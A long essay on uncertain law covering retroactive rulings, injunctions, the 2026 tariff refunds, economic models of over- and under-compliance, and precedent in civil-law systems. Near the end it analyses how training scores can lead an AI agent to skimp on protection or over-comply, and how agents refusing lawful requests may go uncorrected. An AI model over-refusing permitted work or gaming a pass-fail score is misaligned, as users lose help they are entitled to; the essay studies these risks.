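Texas's 2021 abortion law, which Mitchell reportedly wrote, let private people sue anyone who performed an abortion after a doctor could detect cardiac activity, for at least $10,000 per abortion. It also barred defendants from relying on a decision that a court later overruled, even if the decision was good law when they acted. *The Enduring Protection of Prospective Relief* (Yeomans 2023) cites a finding that abortions in Texas fell by half after the law took effect, although *Roe v. Wade* still protected them. An injunction was almost never in force against the law, so the drop shows how well penalties deter people from using a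 constitutional right, but shows much less about how far an injunction would have reassured them.

Yeomans accepts that a court can't delete a statute, but denies that people who relied on an injunction can therefore be punished. Federal courts let people challenge a law before breaking it because having to give up a protected activity for fear of punishment is an injury. Courts can hear a case only if they can remedy the injury. If the state could later punish people for what they did under an injunction, they would still have that fear, so the injunction wouldn't remedy the injury. Texas's attorney general used the same logic in reverse, arguing that a court should refuse an election official an injunction because it could not protect her from later prosecution.

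Her best precedent is *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920). Oklahoma limited what a laundry company could charge and fined it $500 for each day it charged more. The company could challenge the limits only by breaking them and waiting for the state to act. The Supreme Court told the lower court to block the fines that built up during the lawsuit, even if the limits proved lawful, provided the company had reasonable grounds to contest them. This counts strongly against the view that judges can never give lasting protection. But the Court had found that the state's procedure violated the Constitution, so the decision may not cover people who had a safer way to challenge a law.

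The Supreme Court's decision in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) gives Stevens some support. According to LexBlog, the Court held that people who win a preliminary injunction can't recover their legal fees on that basis, because it gives them no "enduring judicial relief on the merits". The Court did not decide whether the injunction protected conduct.

Other defences may protect people even if the injunction doesn't. The government usually has five years to prosecute a federal crime, and many states excuse a defendant who reasonably relied on a court's statement of the law. In Louisiana, that statement must be in a final judgment of a court of last resort, while Illinois also accepts appeals court decisions. These defences apply to crimes, and Mitchell points out that a mistake about the law doesn't excuse a person from civil liability.

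### Whom an injunction protects

Federal judges sometimes issued injunctions that stopped the government from applying a policy to anyone in the country. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that such orders probably exceed judges' powers. The case arose from President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. An injunction may now be no broader than necessary to give complete relief to the people or organisations that sued.

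Broader relief is still possible. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and an injunction can cover the whole class. A state that sues may also need a broad order to get complete relief. The Court did not decide whether judges may set aside a federal regulation for everybody.

A headline such as "Judge blocks new rule" is therefore a poor basis for telling a user that the rule no longer applies. If the user is neither a party nor a member of a class the order protects, officials may be free to enforce the rule against her without waiting for an appeal. Mitchell notes that an injunction against officials may also leave private people free to sue. An agent can still use the judge's reasoning to predict how another court would rule, but it should treat whether the order protects its user as a separate question.

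### Why new rulings apply to old conduct

Virginia used to tax the pensions of retired federal employees but not those of its own retirees. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that a similar Michigan tax was unlawful, and federal retirees in Virginia asked for refunds of tax paid in earlier years. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the Court held that the 1989 ruling covered those years. Once the Court has applied a rule of federal law to the parties in front of it, every court must apply that rule to all cases still open, including those about events before the ruling. The Court left the remedy to Virginia's courts.

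The traditional explanation for applying a ruling to earlier conduct is that the judge declares what the law already was. A year after *Harper*, the Court said that its reading of a statute settles "what the statute meant before as well as after the decision". This fits Dworkin's view that hard cases have right answers. But if Hart is right that judges sometimes make new law, some rulings hold people to a standard they could not have found when they acted.

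On either view, if rulings applied only to the future, the Court would have to either deny the benefit of the ruling to the person who won the case, which would give people little reason to sue, or give it to her and refuse it to others in the same position.

For about two decades, the Court accepted some of that unfairness. In *Linkletter v. Walker* (1965), a prisoner asked the Court to apply a 1961 decision that barred state courts from using illegally seized evidence. His conviction had become final before that decision, and the Court refused. It said that the Constitution neither required nor forbade applying new rulings to old cases. Judges should consider the purpose of the new rule, how far people had relied on the old one, and how disruptive the change would be. The Court later used similar tests in civil cases and in criminal appeals that were still open, and critics found the results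 inconsistent. It abandoned the approach for open criminal appeals in 1987 and rejected it for civil cases in *Harper*. New rulings still usually don't reopen convictions that are already final.

The present rule can be harsh. For more than thirty years, federal courts in the Ninth Circuit had given investors a fairly long time to sue for securities fraud. In 1991 the Supreme Court set a shorter limit and applied it to investors who had relied on the old one. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected that these investors had lost their case "because they were unable to predict the future". But Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had written in 1910 that judicial decisions had operated retrospectively "for near a thousand years".

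A ruling that covers the past doesn't always lead to compensation. In 2018 the Supreme Court overruled a 1977 decision that had let public-sector unions charge fees to workers who weren't members. Some of those workers sued for refunds. Yeomans lists decisions from seven federal appeals courts, all of which refused to order them, mostly because the unions had relied in good faith on what was then the law. A forecaster therefore needs to predict both whether a court would find the conduct unlawful and what remedy it would order.

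### Limits in criminal cases

The Constitution forbids legislatures from punishing an act that was innocent when someone did it. The Supreme Court has applied a weaker version of this ban to judges, based on the right to fair notice.

In 1960, two Black students sat down in the restaurant of a drugstore in Columbia, South Carolina, and refused to leave when the manager told them to. The state's trespass law covered people who entered after being told not to, and nobody had told the students that. South Carolina's highest court extended the law to people who stayed after being told to leave. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the US Supreme Court overturned the students' convictions. It held that a court can't apply a new reading of a criminal statute to earlier conduct if the reading is "unexpected and indefensible" given the law at the time.

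In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the defendants had transported films before the Supreme Court broadened its definition of obscenity in 1973. The Court held that the defendants were entitled to the older definition, which covered only material "utterly without redeeming social value".

*Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001) shows how limited the protection against retroactive rulings can be. Wilbert Rogers stabbed a man who died fifteen months later. Under an old common law rule, a killing was murder only if the victim died within a year and a day. Tennessee's highest court abolished the rule in his case and upheld his murder conviction, and the US Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. The rule came from a time when doctors could not tell what had caused a delayed death, and most other states that had considered it had already dropped it. The majority therefore thought that abolishing it was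 not unexpected.

A circuit split can also make a later change in the law foreseeable. The Eighth Circuit had held that a federal law against false statements did not cover certain lies to investigators. Larry Rodgers, who lived in that circuit, falsely told the FBI that someone had kidnapped his wife. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected the Eighth Circuit's reading and allowed the prosecution. It said that reliance on the earlier decision would not have helped him, because other circuits disagreed and a ruling against him was "reasonably foreseeable". On this reasoning, conduct can be a federal crime even if binding precedent in the person's own circuit allowed it at the time.

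The European Court of Human Rights asks a similar question under Article 7 of the European Convention, which forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes at the time. In *S.W. v. United Kingdom* (1995), a man had raped his wife in 1990, when English law was still thought to give husbands immunity. The country's highest court ended the immunity in 1991. The European Court found no violation, because English judges had been gradually narrowing the immunity and the man could reasonably have foreseen its end. It added that abandoning the immunity was consistent with respect for human dignity.

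The European Court reached the opposite result in *Del Río Prada v. Spain* (2013). Inés del Río Prada, a member of the Basque armed group ETA, had sentences totalling more than 3,000 years, of which she could serve at most 30. She had earned time off by working in prison. The Spanish authorities had always subtracted such time from the 30 years, which would have freed her in July 2008. In 2006, Spain's Supreme Court decided to subtract it from the individual sentences instead, so it no longer shortened her time in prison, and her release date moved to June 2017. The European Court held that she could not have foreseen this change and that Spain should release her.

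In all these cases, a person's protection depends on how predictable the change was, so accurate legal forecasting could weaken that protection. If everyone had cheap software that forecast a 60% chance that a court would abandon an old rule, a defendant would find it harder to argue that the change was unexpected. American courts look mainly at the legal sources, so one agent's private forecast probably wouldn't decide whether a change was foreseeable. The European Court considers what a person could have foreseen with legal advice, which may eventually include advice from AI.

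### A year of unlawful tariffs

In early 2025, President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues (2026), in *The Supreme Court Update*, give the initial rates as 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China. In April, he added a tariff of at least 10% on imports from almost every country.

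In May 2025 the Court of International Trade, a specialised federal court, ruled against the tariffs. So did a district court in Washington, which granted the toy company Learning Resources a preliminary injunction. Stays kept both decisions from taking effect, and importers went on paying even after an appeals court agreed with the trade court in August. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the statute doesn't allow any tariffs.

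Greil (2026), in *Some Technical Questions About SCOTUS AI*, notes that Chief Justice Roberts's opinion closely tracked the Washington judge's reasoning. But the justices ordered the toy company's case dismissed because the company had sued in the wrong court, as the National Agricultural Law Center explains in *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*. A higher court can therefore cancel an order even when it accepts the order's reasoning on the main question.

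Clark Hill's *Supreme Court Overturns Trump's IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) reads the decision as making the tariffs unlawful from the beginning. But the justices left the lower courts to decide who should get refunds and how, as EY (2026) reported the same day. In March, Judge Richard Eaton of the trade court ruled that every importer who had paid was entitled to a refund, and then ordered universal refunds. The government argues that only importers who sued should get them. Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ* reports the government's claim that Supreme Court precedent forbids universal relief, which raises the same issue as *CASA*.

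Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, puts the tariff refunds due to more than 330,000 importers at $166 billion. The government had returned more than $115 billion by August. Thousands of small businesses and online shoppers were still waiting, some because of technical errors or missing paperwork, others because a larger company had formally imported their goods. In October the trade court certified a class action that could cover all importers. The government has until December 9 to respond to a request for automatic refunds with interest. Finkelstein, in *Why Importers Should Assess IEEPA Refund Claims Now*, warns that importers who wait may miss the deadline to sue over shipments whose duties customs officials have already made final.

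An agent could have foreseen the ruling, as traders in prediction markets did. But an agent that treated the forecast as law and refused to pay would have risked penalties and left its user's goods at the port. Paying was safer, because the user could claim the money back. The forecast was still a reason to keep records, watch the deadlines and perhaps sue early. The refund dispute has since made these steps more important.

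### Predicting the court that will judge the act

Like Holmes's bad man, a person who wants to avoid liability has to predict how the court that eventually judges the act will rule. Suppose precedent in the user's circuit allows a practice that another circuit forbids. A court in the user's circuit would almost certainly uphold the practice today. But suppose there is a 30% chance that the Supreme Court takes up the question before the time limit for suing expires, and a 60% chance that it would then forbid the practice. The chance that a later Supreme Court ruling makes today's conduct unlawful is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%.

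The seriousness of that 18% depends on whether the statute carries civil or criminal liability and on what the user relied on. The table shows roughly where the user stands under federal law if a court later rules the other way.

| What the user relied on | Civil liability | Criminal punishment |
|---|---|---|
| A Supreme Court decision | Possible | Very probably barred |
| Precedent in the user's circuit, with no sign of disagreement elsewhere | Possible | Probably barred |
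| Precedent in the user's circuit, with other circuits disagreeing | Possible | Possible |
| An injunction that a higher court later lifts | Possible, but undecided | Undecided, with stronger defences |

Predicting the later court is less suitable for deciding what an agent may do, because the ruling may be too far off to forecast. In 1975, nobody could have reliably predicted whether the Supreme Court would overrule *Roe v. Wade*, which it did in 2022. The agent should therefore follow binding precedent while it stands and tell the user how likely it is to change. The user needs to know this because a later ruling that settles what a statute always meant also determines what is legal now, so a forecast of today's judges can be wrong about today's law. In the example with the 18% chance, the agent could go ahead, but it should warn the user that she may later owe damages and that, because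 the circuits disagree, her own circuit's precedent might not protect her from prosecution either.

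## Over-compliance and under-compliance when the standard is uncertain

Many laws require a degree of something instead of forbidding an act outright. A driver has to take "reasonable" care, and a company that wants to sell a business tax-free may have to transfer "substantially all" of its assets. Someone who can't tell where a court will draw the line might do more than the court is likely to require, to be safe, or less, because she may get away with it.

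John Calfee and Richard Craswell showed in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) that uncertainty can lead people to over-comply or under-comply. They set out the mathematics in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a 1985 working paper that became a journal article in 1986. Their model assumes that people are risk-neutral, meaning they treat a 50% chance of losing $10 like a certain loss of $5.

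### The two incentives

Suppose a company stores its customers' data and spends *x* thousand dollars on protecting it. Some leaks will still happen, and the expected harm to customers is *L*(*x*) thousand dollars. A court will later decide that reasonable care meant spending *s* thousand dollars. If the company spent less than that, it has to pay for all the harm. Otherwise it pays nothing.

The company doesn't know *s* when it chooses *x*. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that *s* turns out to be no higher than *x*, so that 1 − *F*(*x*) is the chance of liability. The company wants to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

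*x* + [1 − *F*(*x*)] *L*(*x*)

At the best level of care, spending slightly more would cost exactly as much as it saved:

1 = [1 − *F*(*x*)] × [−*L*′(*x*)] + *f*(*x*) × *L*(*x*)

The 1 is the cost of another unit of care. *L*′(*x*) is the rate at which expected harm changes as *x* rises, which is negative because care reduces harm. *f*(*x*) is the rate at which the chance of escaping liability rises.

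The first term on the right is what the company saves by causing less harm. Customers benefit from the whole reduction, but the company benefits only to the extent that it would have had to pay, so it is tempted to take too little care. The second term is what it saves by becoming less likely to pay at all. That saving comes at the customers' expense, so it tempts the company to take too much care. (Calfee and Craswell measure harmful activity instead of care, which reverses the signs.)

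### A worked example

Let *L*(*x*) be 100/(1 + *x*). The total of care and harm, *x* + 100/(1 + *x*), is smallest when 100/(1 + *x*)² = 1, which gives *x* = 9. Society therefore does best by spending $9,000 on care and accepting $10,000 of expected harm. Suppose courts aim for this level and are right on average, with *s* following a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 9.

When the standard deviation is $1,000, a company that spends $9,000 on care has a 50% chance of liability. At that level, more care reduces harm by $1,000 for each extra $1,000 spent, and the company expects to save half of that, or $500. More care also lowers the chance of liability at a rate of 40 percentage points per $1,000, which is worth another $4,000 because $10,000 of harm is at stake. The company therefore keeps adding care until it spends $10,600, where the two savings have fallen to $40 and $960 and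 together equal the extra $1,000 spent.

With a standard deviation of 20, the first term at *x* = 9 is still 0.5, but the bell curve is now so flat that another $1,000 of care reduces the chance of liability by only 2 percentage points, which is worth $200. That $1,000 saves only $700 in total, so the company cuts back. It stops at about 7.4, where the terms are 0.75 and 0.24 and further cuts would no longer save money.

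| Care (*x*) | Expected harm | Chance of liability, SD 1 | Total cost, SD 1 | Chance of liability, SD 20 | Total cost, SD 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.3 | 99.9% | 20.3 | 56% | 14.0 |
| 7.4 | 11.9 | 95% | 18.7 | 53% | **13.7** |
| 9 | 10.0 | 50% | 14.0 | 50% | 14.0 |
| 10.6 | 8.6 | 5% | **11.1** | 47% | 14.6 |
| 12 | 7.7 | 0.1% | 12.0 | 44% | 15.4 |

A little extra care makes the company almost safe from liability when it has a fairly good idea of the standard, but no affordable amount of care is enough if it has very little idea. The incentives to over-comply and under-comply balance when the company's uncertainty about the standard has a standard deviation of about 8.

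The reversal in this example depends on an artificial feature of the bell curve. With a standard deviation of 20, about a third of the curve lies below zero, which can only mean that the court would require no care at all. If we cut off that part and kept the shape of the rest, the average standard would be about 20, and the company would spend about 9.2. Calfee and Craswell likewise found that too much care is quite likely even when courts are equally likely to err in either direction. Too little care was most likely when the best policy was to remove nearly all the risk, because little harm is then left to be liable for.

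Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, objects that for much of the law nobody knows the social optimum. There is no theory, for instance, of what share of its assets a company ought to transfer in a tax-free sale. He prefers to measure compliance by the probability that a court would find the conduct lawful. When he reran Calfee and Craswell's simulations with this measure, more certainty generally meant more compliance. The same is true in the example, where the company has about a 95% chance of meeting the standard when the standard deviation is 1 and about a 47% chance when it is 20.

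### Paying only for the harm the shortfall caused

The model assumes that a careless company pays for all the harm, including harm that proper care would not have prevented. Marcel Kahan questioned this in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (1989). Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, retells his example of a cricket ground that needs a fence. Suppose a ten-foot fence is best for society, but every court wrongly demands eleven feet. If the owner builds ten feet and a ball flies over at twenty, an eleven-foot fence wouldn't have stopped it, so the owner shouldn't have to pay. The owner is liable only for balls that pass between ten and eleven feet. Because ten feet is the best height, the extra foot of fence would cost more than the harm those balls do, so the owner still builds ten feet.

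Under this rule, a company that falls just short of the standard owes almost nothing, so it gains little by meeting it. The second term in the equation disappears, leaving only the incentive to take too little care. In the data example, the company would spend about 8.1 instead of 10.6 when the standard deviation is 1, and about 6.4 when it is 20.

Schwartz finds Kahan's rule persuasive in principle but doubts that courts can always apply it. A court can easily tell whether a ball would have cleared a higher fence, but it is harder to tell whether a driver would still have hit someone at a slightly lower speed. Schwartz thinks that in cases like the second, courts often ignore whether the accident would have happened anyway and make the driver pay for all the harm. Data leaks seem closer to the speeding case, because it is rarely clear whether spending another $1,000 on security would have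 stopped a hacker. Hylton (2015), in *Causation and Care in Tort Law*, adds that even when courts do consider causation, people may take too much or too little care, depending on the probabilities of the events that cause the harm.

### Enforcement, multiples and advice

Weak enforcement can cause a sudden drop in care. Suppose the standard deviation is 1. If only half the harmed customers sue, the company still spends about 10.1 on care, because a little extra care makes it unlikely to be found negligent. If only a fifth sue, it stops trying to meet the standard and spends about 3.5. It is then almost certain to be found negligent, but it expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm.

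Regulators often pursue the worst offenders first, which gives companies another reason to stay well within the legal limit. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), Baker and Raskolnikov show that vaguer law makes companies worse off when regulators do this. But vaguer law can benefit companies that act only after a cautious regulator has approved their plans.

Calfee and Craswell showed that multiplying damages, a traditional remedy for weak enforcement, can lead companies to take too much care when the standard is uncertain. Under the traditional rule, offenders who pay only half the time should pay double. With a standard deviation of 20, a company that takes the right amount of care has a 50% chance of liability, so the rule would double the damages and the company would spend about 10.8. The correct multiple is about 1.4.

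With a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a multiple of only 0.22, which is meant to stop the company from taking too much care. But the formula accounts for only small changes in care. At that multiple, the company would do better to ignore the standard and spend about 3.7.

Raskolnikov thinks that a regulator who wants compliance should multiply penalties only to offset the chance that offenders go undetected, not the chance that a court finds their conduct lawful. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) argues that higher fines may also backfire when the law is unclear by making people less willing to punish, which weakens the deterrent.

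Calfee and Craswell argue that risk-averse people have a stronger incentive to take extra care, because they will pay more than the average saving to reduce the chance of a large loss. The argument is convincing when a little more care removes most of the risk, but less so when the law is very vague, because a company that spends heavily on care and still loses is worse off than if it had spent nothing extra.

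The company could also pay a lawyer to reduce its uncertainty about the standard. A lawyer who knew the standard exactly would save it about $2,100 when the standard deviation is 1, and about $4,400 when the standard deviation is 20. The company will not pay more than that for advice, and real advice is worth less because it is imperfect. *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?* models how lawyers predict rulings, and concludes that their estimates will vary widely and follow their own opinions of the case. The results of an experiment with 215 law students and four cases largely matched this.

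Raskolnikov expects legal advice to make people less compliant over time. Lawyers gradually settle on a shared reading of a vague term, even if no court has confirmed it, and clients press them to accept cheaper and cheaper ways of satisfying it. A regulator can stop this by making the law clearer. For example, in 2004 Congress imposed heavier taxes on some companies that moved abroad without "substantial business activities" in their new country. The tax authorities tried two vague tests before settling in 2015 on a requirement that 25% of the company's employees, pay, assets and income be in that country.

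### How people respond to vague standards

When Schwartz reviewed this literature in 1998, he found no evidence of how often courts set the wrong standard or how people reacted to the risk. Field evidence is hard to collect because researchers can see what a company did but not which standards it thought a court might apply. In a laboratory, researchers can set the range of possible standards.

Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, ran the most direct test. Participants chose how much of an activity to engage in, and the researchers varied how unpredictable the legal limit was. As Calfee and Craswell's model predicts, people were too cautious only when the limit varied a little, and not cautious enough when it varied a lot. But even the smallest amount of variability made individual behaviour erratic. A real population may therefore follow the model on average even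 though many people in it behave quite differently.

Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States versions of a hypothetical scenario. The expected penalty was the same in every version, but the uncertainty came from vague law in some and from patchy enforcement of clear law in others. Students were less willing to comply when the law was vague. Perhaps vagueness makes it easier for people to believe they are doing nothing wrong. The study was a survey, so it measured what students said they would do.

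Vague instructions can also fail because people don't know what to do. In *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance* (2018), participants edited a document. The researchers varied whether the instructions were general or detailed, whether they mentioned good faith, and whether anyone would review the work. Participants did better with detailed instructions, at least in tasks like this, where they needed guidance.

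People don't always weigh penalties. In *Norms as obligations*, Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025) studied whether people look for information that would excuse selfish behaviour. According to a summary by UniDistance Suisse, the university where one of them works, a legal norm made people search less, and compliance was high, whether the norm told them to be generous or selfish. This fits Hart's view that people treat rules as reasons, and it suggests that Calfee and Craswell's model describes Holmes's bad man better than it describes most people.

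### Agents that pay no damages

An AI agent doesn't pay damages, so the incentives in the model act on the people who do, and affect the agent only through its training and instructions. It is also unsettled who those people are. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls it an open question whether whoever deploys an agent should face strict liability, which means paying for harm regardless of how careful they were. Strict liability would remove the distortion in the data example, because the company would always pay for the harm and so would spend 9 however vague the standard was.

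If courts ask instead whether a developer took reasonable care, the developer is in the same position as the company in the example. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a more specific test of whether the developer built in particular features that keep the user involved in the agent's plans. Courts have not yet adopted it, so it is one more standard that a developer might have to meet. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) warns that a stricter standard for specialised agents could deter large developers from building them.

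The designers must also decide how bad each kind of mistake is. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that nobody can list every acceptable action in advance for a human or AI agent. The law deals with this through implied authority and penalties for misbehaviour. The objective that designers give an AI agent has the same gap.

A pass-or-fail score can lead an agent to spend nothing on protection when the standard is very uncertain. Suppose an agent chooses the company's level of data protection, and its training deducts one point for each $1,000 it spends and 20 points if a reviewer finds the protection inadequate. If the required spending has a standard deviation of $1,000, the agent spends about $11,000. If the standard deviation is $20,000, it spends nothing, because each $1,000 reduces the chance of failing by at most 2 percentage points. That lowers the expected penalty by at most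 0.4 points, less than the one point deducted for spending the money. Unlike the company in the original example, this agent has no reason to reduce the harm itself.

Designers who tell an agent to be 95% sure that it meets the standard create the opposite problem, because the agent becomes more over-cautious as the law gets vaguer. It would spend about $10,600 with a standard deviation of 1, much like the company, but about $42,000 with a standard deviation of 20.

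An agent often can't adjust its level of care and must either act or refuse. If its designers consider one illegal act as bad as nine refusals of lawful requests, it should refuse whenever the chance of illegality is above 10%. Users complain about refusals, but minor violations may never be discovered, so a developer that responds mainly to complaints will tend to make its agents too permissive unless it expects to be held liable for the violations.

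Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 companies each ask a different lawyer about a vague rule, and each lawyer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. About 100 companies will get bad advice, almost certainly between 70 and 130. If they all use one model with the same 10% chance of error, there is a 90% chance that none gets bad advice and a 10% chance that all do. The difference is smaller in practice because lawyers also copy each other. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how shared errors could let a single ruling change the risk of every policy an insurer has sold.

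Overconfidence is especially harmful when every copy of a model shares it. If the model estimates a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 20, it will choose 10.6 and calculate a 5% chance of liability. Every company that relies on it will actually face a 47% chance.

A developer can correct such an error in every copy at once, but first has to find out about it. If the copies are too permissive, somebody will probably sue. If they all refuse to do something lawful, there may be no conduct to sue over, and so no ruling to show the developer that the copies were too strict.

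## Unsettled law where precedent does not bind

In France and Germany, a company that wants to know what a vague statute requires can rarely find an earlier decision that formally binds the court. Its lawyers start from a code, a statute that sets out the rules for a whole field such as contracts or crime. The French Civil Code forbids judges to refuse to decide a case because the law is unclear or does not address the question, and it also forbids them to lay down general rules in their decisions. A French judge therefore has to answer an unsettled question, but her answer formally binds only the parties to the case.

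Even where precedent does not bind, lawyers treat many questions as settled by the courts. When a high court has answered a question the same way in a long series of cases, the French call the settled line of decisions *jurisprudence constante*. Its authority comes from its consistency rather than from any single ruling. The Council of Europe gives a constitutional reason for following such lines, which is that equality before the law requires courts to decide like cases alike. Scholars also help to settle the law. In German commentaries, they go through a code section by section, reporting how courts have applied each section and which reading prevails.

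A lower German court may disagree with the Federal Court of Justice, the highest court for civil and criminal cases. In civil cases, however, disagreeing gives the loser a ground for appeal, and the higher court will probably reverse the decision. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, describes the Federal Court of Justice's rulings as de facto binding precedents. Rulings of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, by contrast, formally bind other courts. German lawyers normally have to base their advice on the federal courts' decisions even if they think those decisions are wrong, which is close to Holmes's account of what lawyers do.

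French lower courts sometimes resist the high court's position for years. When the Cour de cassation, France's high court for civil and criminal cases, overturns a judgment, it usually sends the case to another appeal court, which may disagree with the high court. If the case returns on the same point, the high court's plenary assembly decides, and the next appeal court must follow its decision on that point. In 2017 the French government capped compensation for unfair dismissal, and several employment tribunals refused to apply the cap because they thought it violated international agreements. The Cour de cassation issued an opinion in July 2019 that the cap was valid, but a tribunal in Grenoble rejected the cap a few days later. The high court upheld the cap in a judgment in May 2022, and an appeal court in Douai departed from that judgment in the autumn.

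### How different common law judges are

In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) gave 299 judges from seven countries the same appeal from an international criminal tribunal, along with a randomly assigned precedent. The precedent barely affected the judges' rulings, and judges from common law countries did not use the documents differently from the others. The experiment therefore did not show the usual contrast, in which common law judges follow precedents and civil law judges follow a code.

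*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an earlier experiment in which a weak precedent had no detectable effect on US federal judges. The judges upheld the decision at rates that differed by 45% between two defendants whose differences were legally irrelevant. In their written reasons, they discussed the precedent and never mentioned those differences.

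The judges in these experiments were applying unfamiliar law, and in the larger study the precedent came from a court of the same rank. The results therefore don't show that judges ignore the courts that can reverse them.

Citations also suggest that the two traditions are close. A comparison of 80 opinions from the highest English and German courts, summarised by ECGI, a network of corporate governance researchers, found that by the 2000s the German judges cited precedent as often as the English ones. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refers to its own earlier judgments in about 95% of its civil decisions.

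A court can cite a decision without following it, so a count of how often lower courts depart from precedent would be better evidence than citations. Appeal statistics are a poor substitute for that count because an appeal can succeed when the trial judge got the facts wrong, as some of the roughly one in five successful German civil appeals may have, and because parties don't appeal every departure. The evidence shows that civil law judges take precedent into account, but not how often they depart from it.

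### Asking the EU's highest court

The European Union has a way to prevent the regional splits that persist in the United States. A national court that doubts what EU law means can pause its case and ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lenaerts (2026), the CJEU's president, explains in *A Constructive Dialogue* that the answer has authority in every member state and that no higher national court may stop a judge from asking.

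A national court whose decision can't be appealed must normally refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Under *CILFIT* (1982), it need not refer a question if the question can't affect the outcome, if the CJEU has already answered it, or if the answer is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt.

To rely on obviousness, the judge must be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to the CJEU and to the other member states' courts of last instance. She must also consider the different language versions of the text, the special vocabulary of EU law, and the purpose of the provision. She therefore has to predict what other judges would think, and taken literally, the test is very demanding. Suppose she thinks that each of the 26 other countries' highest courts has an independent 95% chance of finding her answer obvious. The chance that all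 of them would is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%. Courts' views aren't independent, so the true figure would be higher.

National judges don't apply the test that strictly. *Application of the Cilfit case-law by national courts or tribunals* (2019), a study by the CJEU's research staff, found no member state whose courts systematically checked all the conditions. Judges often discussed only the ones that supported the conclusion they intended to reach.

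In *Remling* (March 2026), the CJEU required courts of last instance to give specific reasons for using an exception to the duty to refer questions to it. The case came from the Dutch Council of State, which had given only summary reasons in 85% of its 11,047 immigration judgments from 2020 to 2023. Judges still don't have to prove in detail that other courts would agree with them. Hilpold (2026) points out in *Per Aspera ad Astra* that individuals still have no right to a reference.

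A reference to the CJEU may also fail to end the doubt. In June 2021, Romania's Constitutional Court refused to give effect to a three-week-old CJEU ruling and told ordinary courts that they could not examine the national law in question. The CJEU held in February 2022 that they could. Romanian judges had contradictory instructions for those eight months from two courts that both claimed final authority.

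Only a court with a live case can ask the CJEU for a preliminary ruling, and these rulings took 17.2 months on average in 2024, according to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law. An AI agent can't use this procedure before it acts, but it could borrow the CILFIT test to decide whether a question is settled, by asking whether competent judges in other EU countries would find the same answer obvious. National judges often skip comparing the 24 language versions of an EU law, but a language model could do this with very little compute.

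### Binding answers from the tax office

Taxpayers can sometimes get a binding answer before they act. In France, this is called a *rescrit*. The taxpayer describes the situation in writing, completely and in good faith, and the tax office normally has three months to reply. If it replies that a tax doesn't apply, it can't later collect that tax by reading the law differently, even if its first reading was wrong. If it doesn't reply, the taxpayer usually has no protection, although for a few tax reliefs silence counts as agreement. Germany has a similar procedure for plans not yet carried out.

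An accurate forecast of how a court would read the statute can therefore still lead to the wrong advice. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a court would find a payment taxable, but its user has a rescrit under which it is not taxable. She can rely on the rescrit if she described the facts correctly, but another taxpayer in the same position can't rely on it.

EU law can override this kind of protection. Ireland gave Apple favourable tax rulings in 1991 and 2007. In 2024 the CJEU confirmed that they were unlawful state aid and Ireland had to recover about €13 billion.

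### What to forecast

When a high court has a settled line of decisions, an agent should normally follow them as it would follow binding precedent in an American circuit. It should treat the law as somewhat more likely to change if it rests on a single ruling rather than twenty consistent ones. For a question of EU law, the agent should predict how the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) would rule, because national courts have to follow that court's interpretation.

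Where there is no consistent line of decisions, it is best to predict the high court's next ruling, using the commentaries as evidence. Commentaries can be very good evidence. For example, Christian Grüneberg, the coordinating editor and namesake of the best-known short commentary on the German Civil Code, has served as a judge on the Federal Court of Justice. But commentators copy each other, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that treated the prevailing commentary as law would give scholars a power that the legal system has not given them.

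A company can settle a case to avoid an unfavourable ruling, so the next ruling on a question may never come. Dispute Resolution Germany, a blog on German litigation, describes how parties prevented new high-court precedents in disputes over Lehman certificates and life insurance while dozens or hundreds of similar cases waited. Since October 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice has been able to choose a pending appeal as a lead case and answer its legal questions even if the parties settle. The answer doesn't formally bind other courts, but a forecaster can use it to help predict how they will rule.

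### Short reasons and secret votes

The methods researchers use to predict American judges' decisions depend on published votes, which most French and German courts don't provide. France's Cour de cassation traditionally explained its decisions in a few dense lines, though it has given fuller reasons in important cases since 2019. A forecaster who sees only a short, apparently unanimous ruling can't tell whether the vote was close and has little evidence of how far the ruling extends to other facts.

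*Piercing the Veil of the Panel* (Engel, 2026) shows how much of the record is missing at the German Constitutional Court. Chambers of three justices, who must agree, decide more than 90% of its cases, most of them without written reasons. The court posted 8,872 rulings online from 1998 to 2024 but received 125,513 cases from 1998 to 2020 alone. When a chamber publishes no reasons, its members need to agree only on the result, so they may have no shared explanation for a forecaster to discover.

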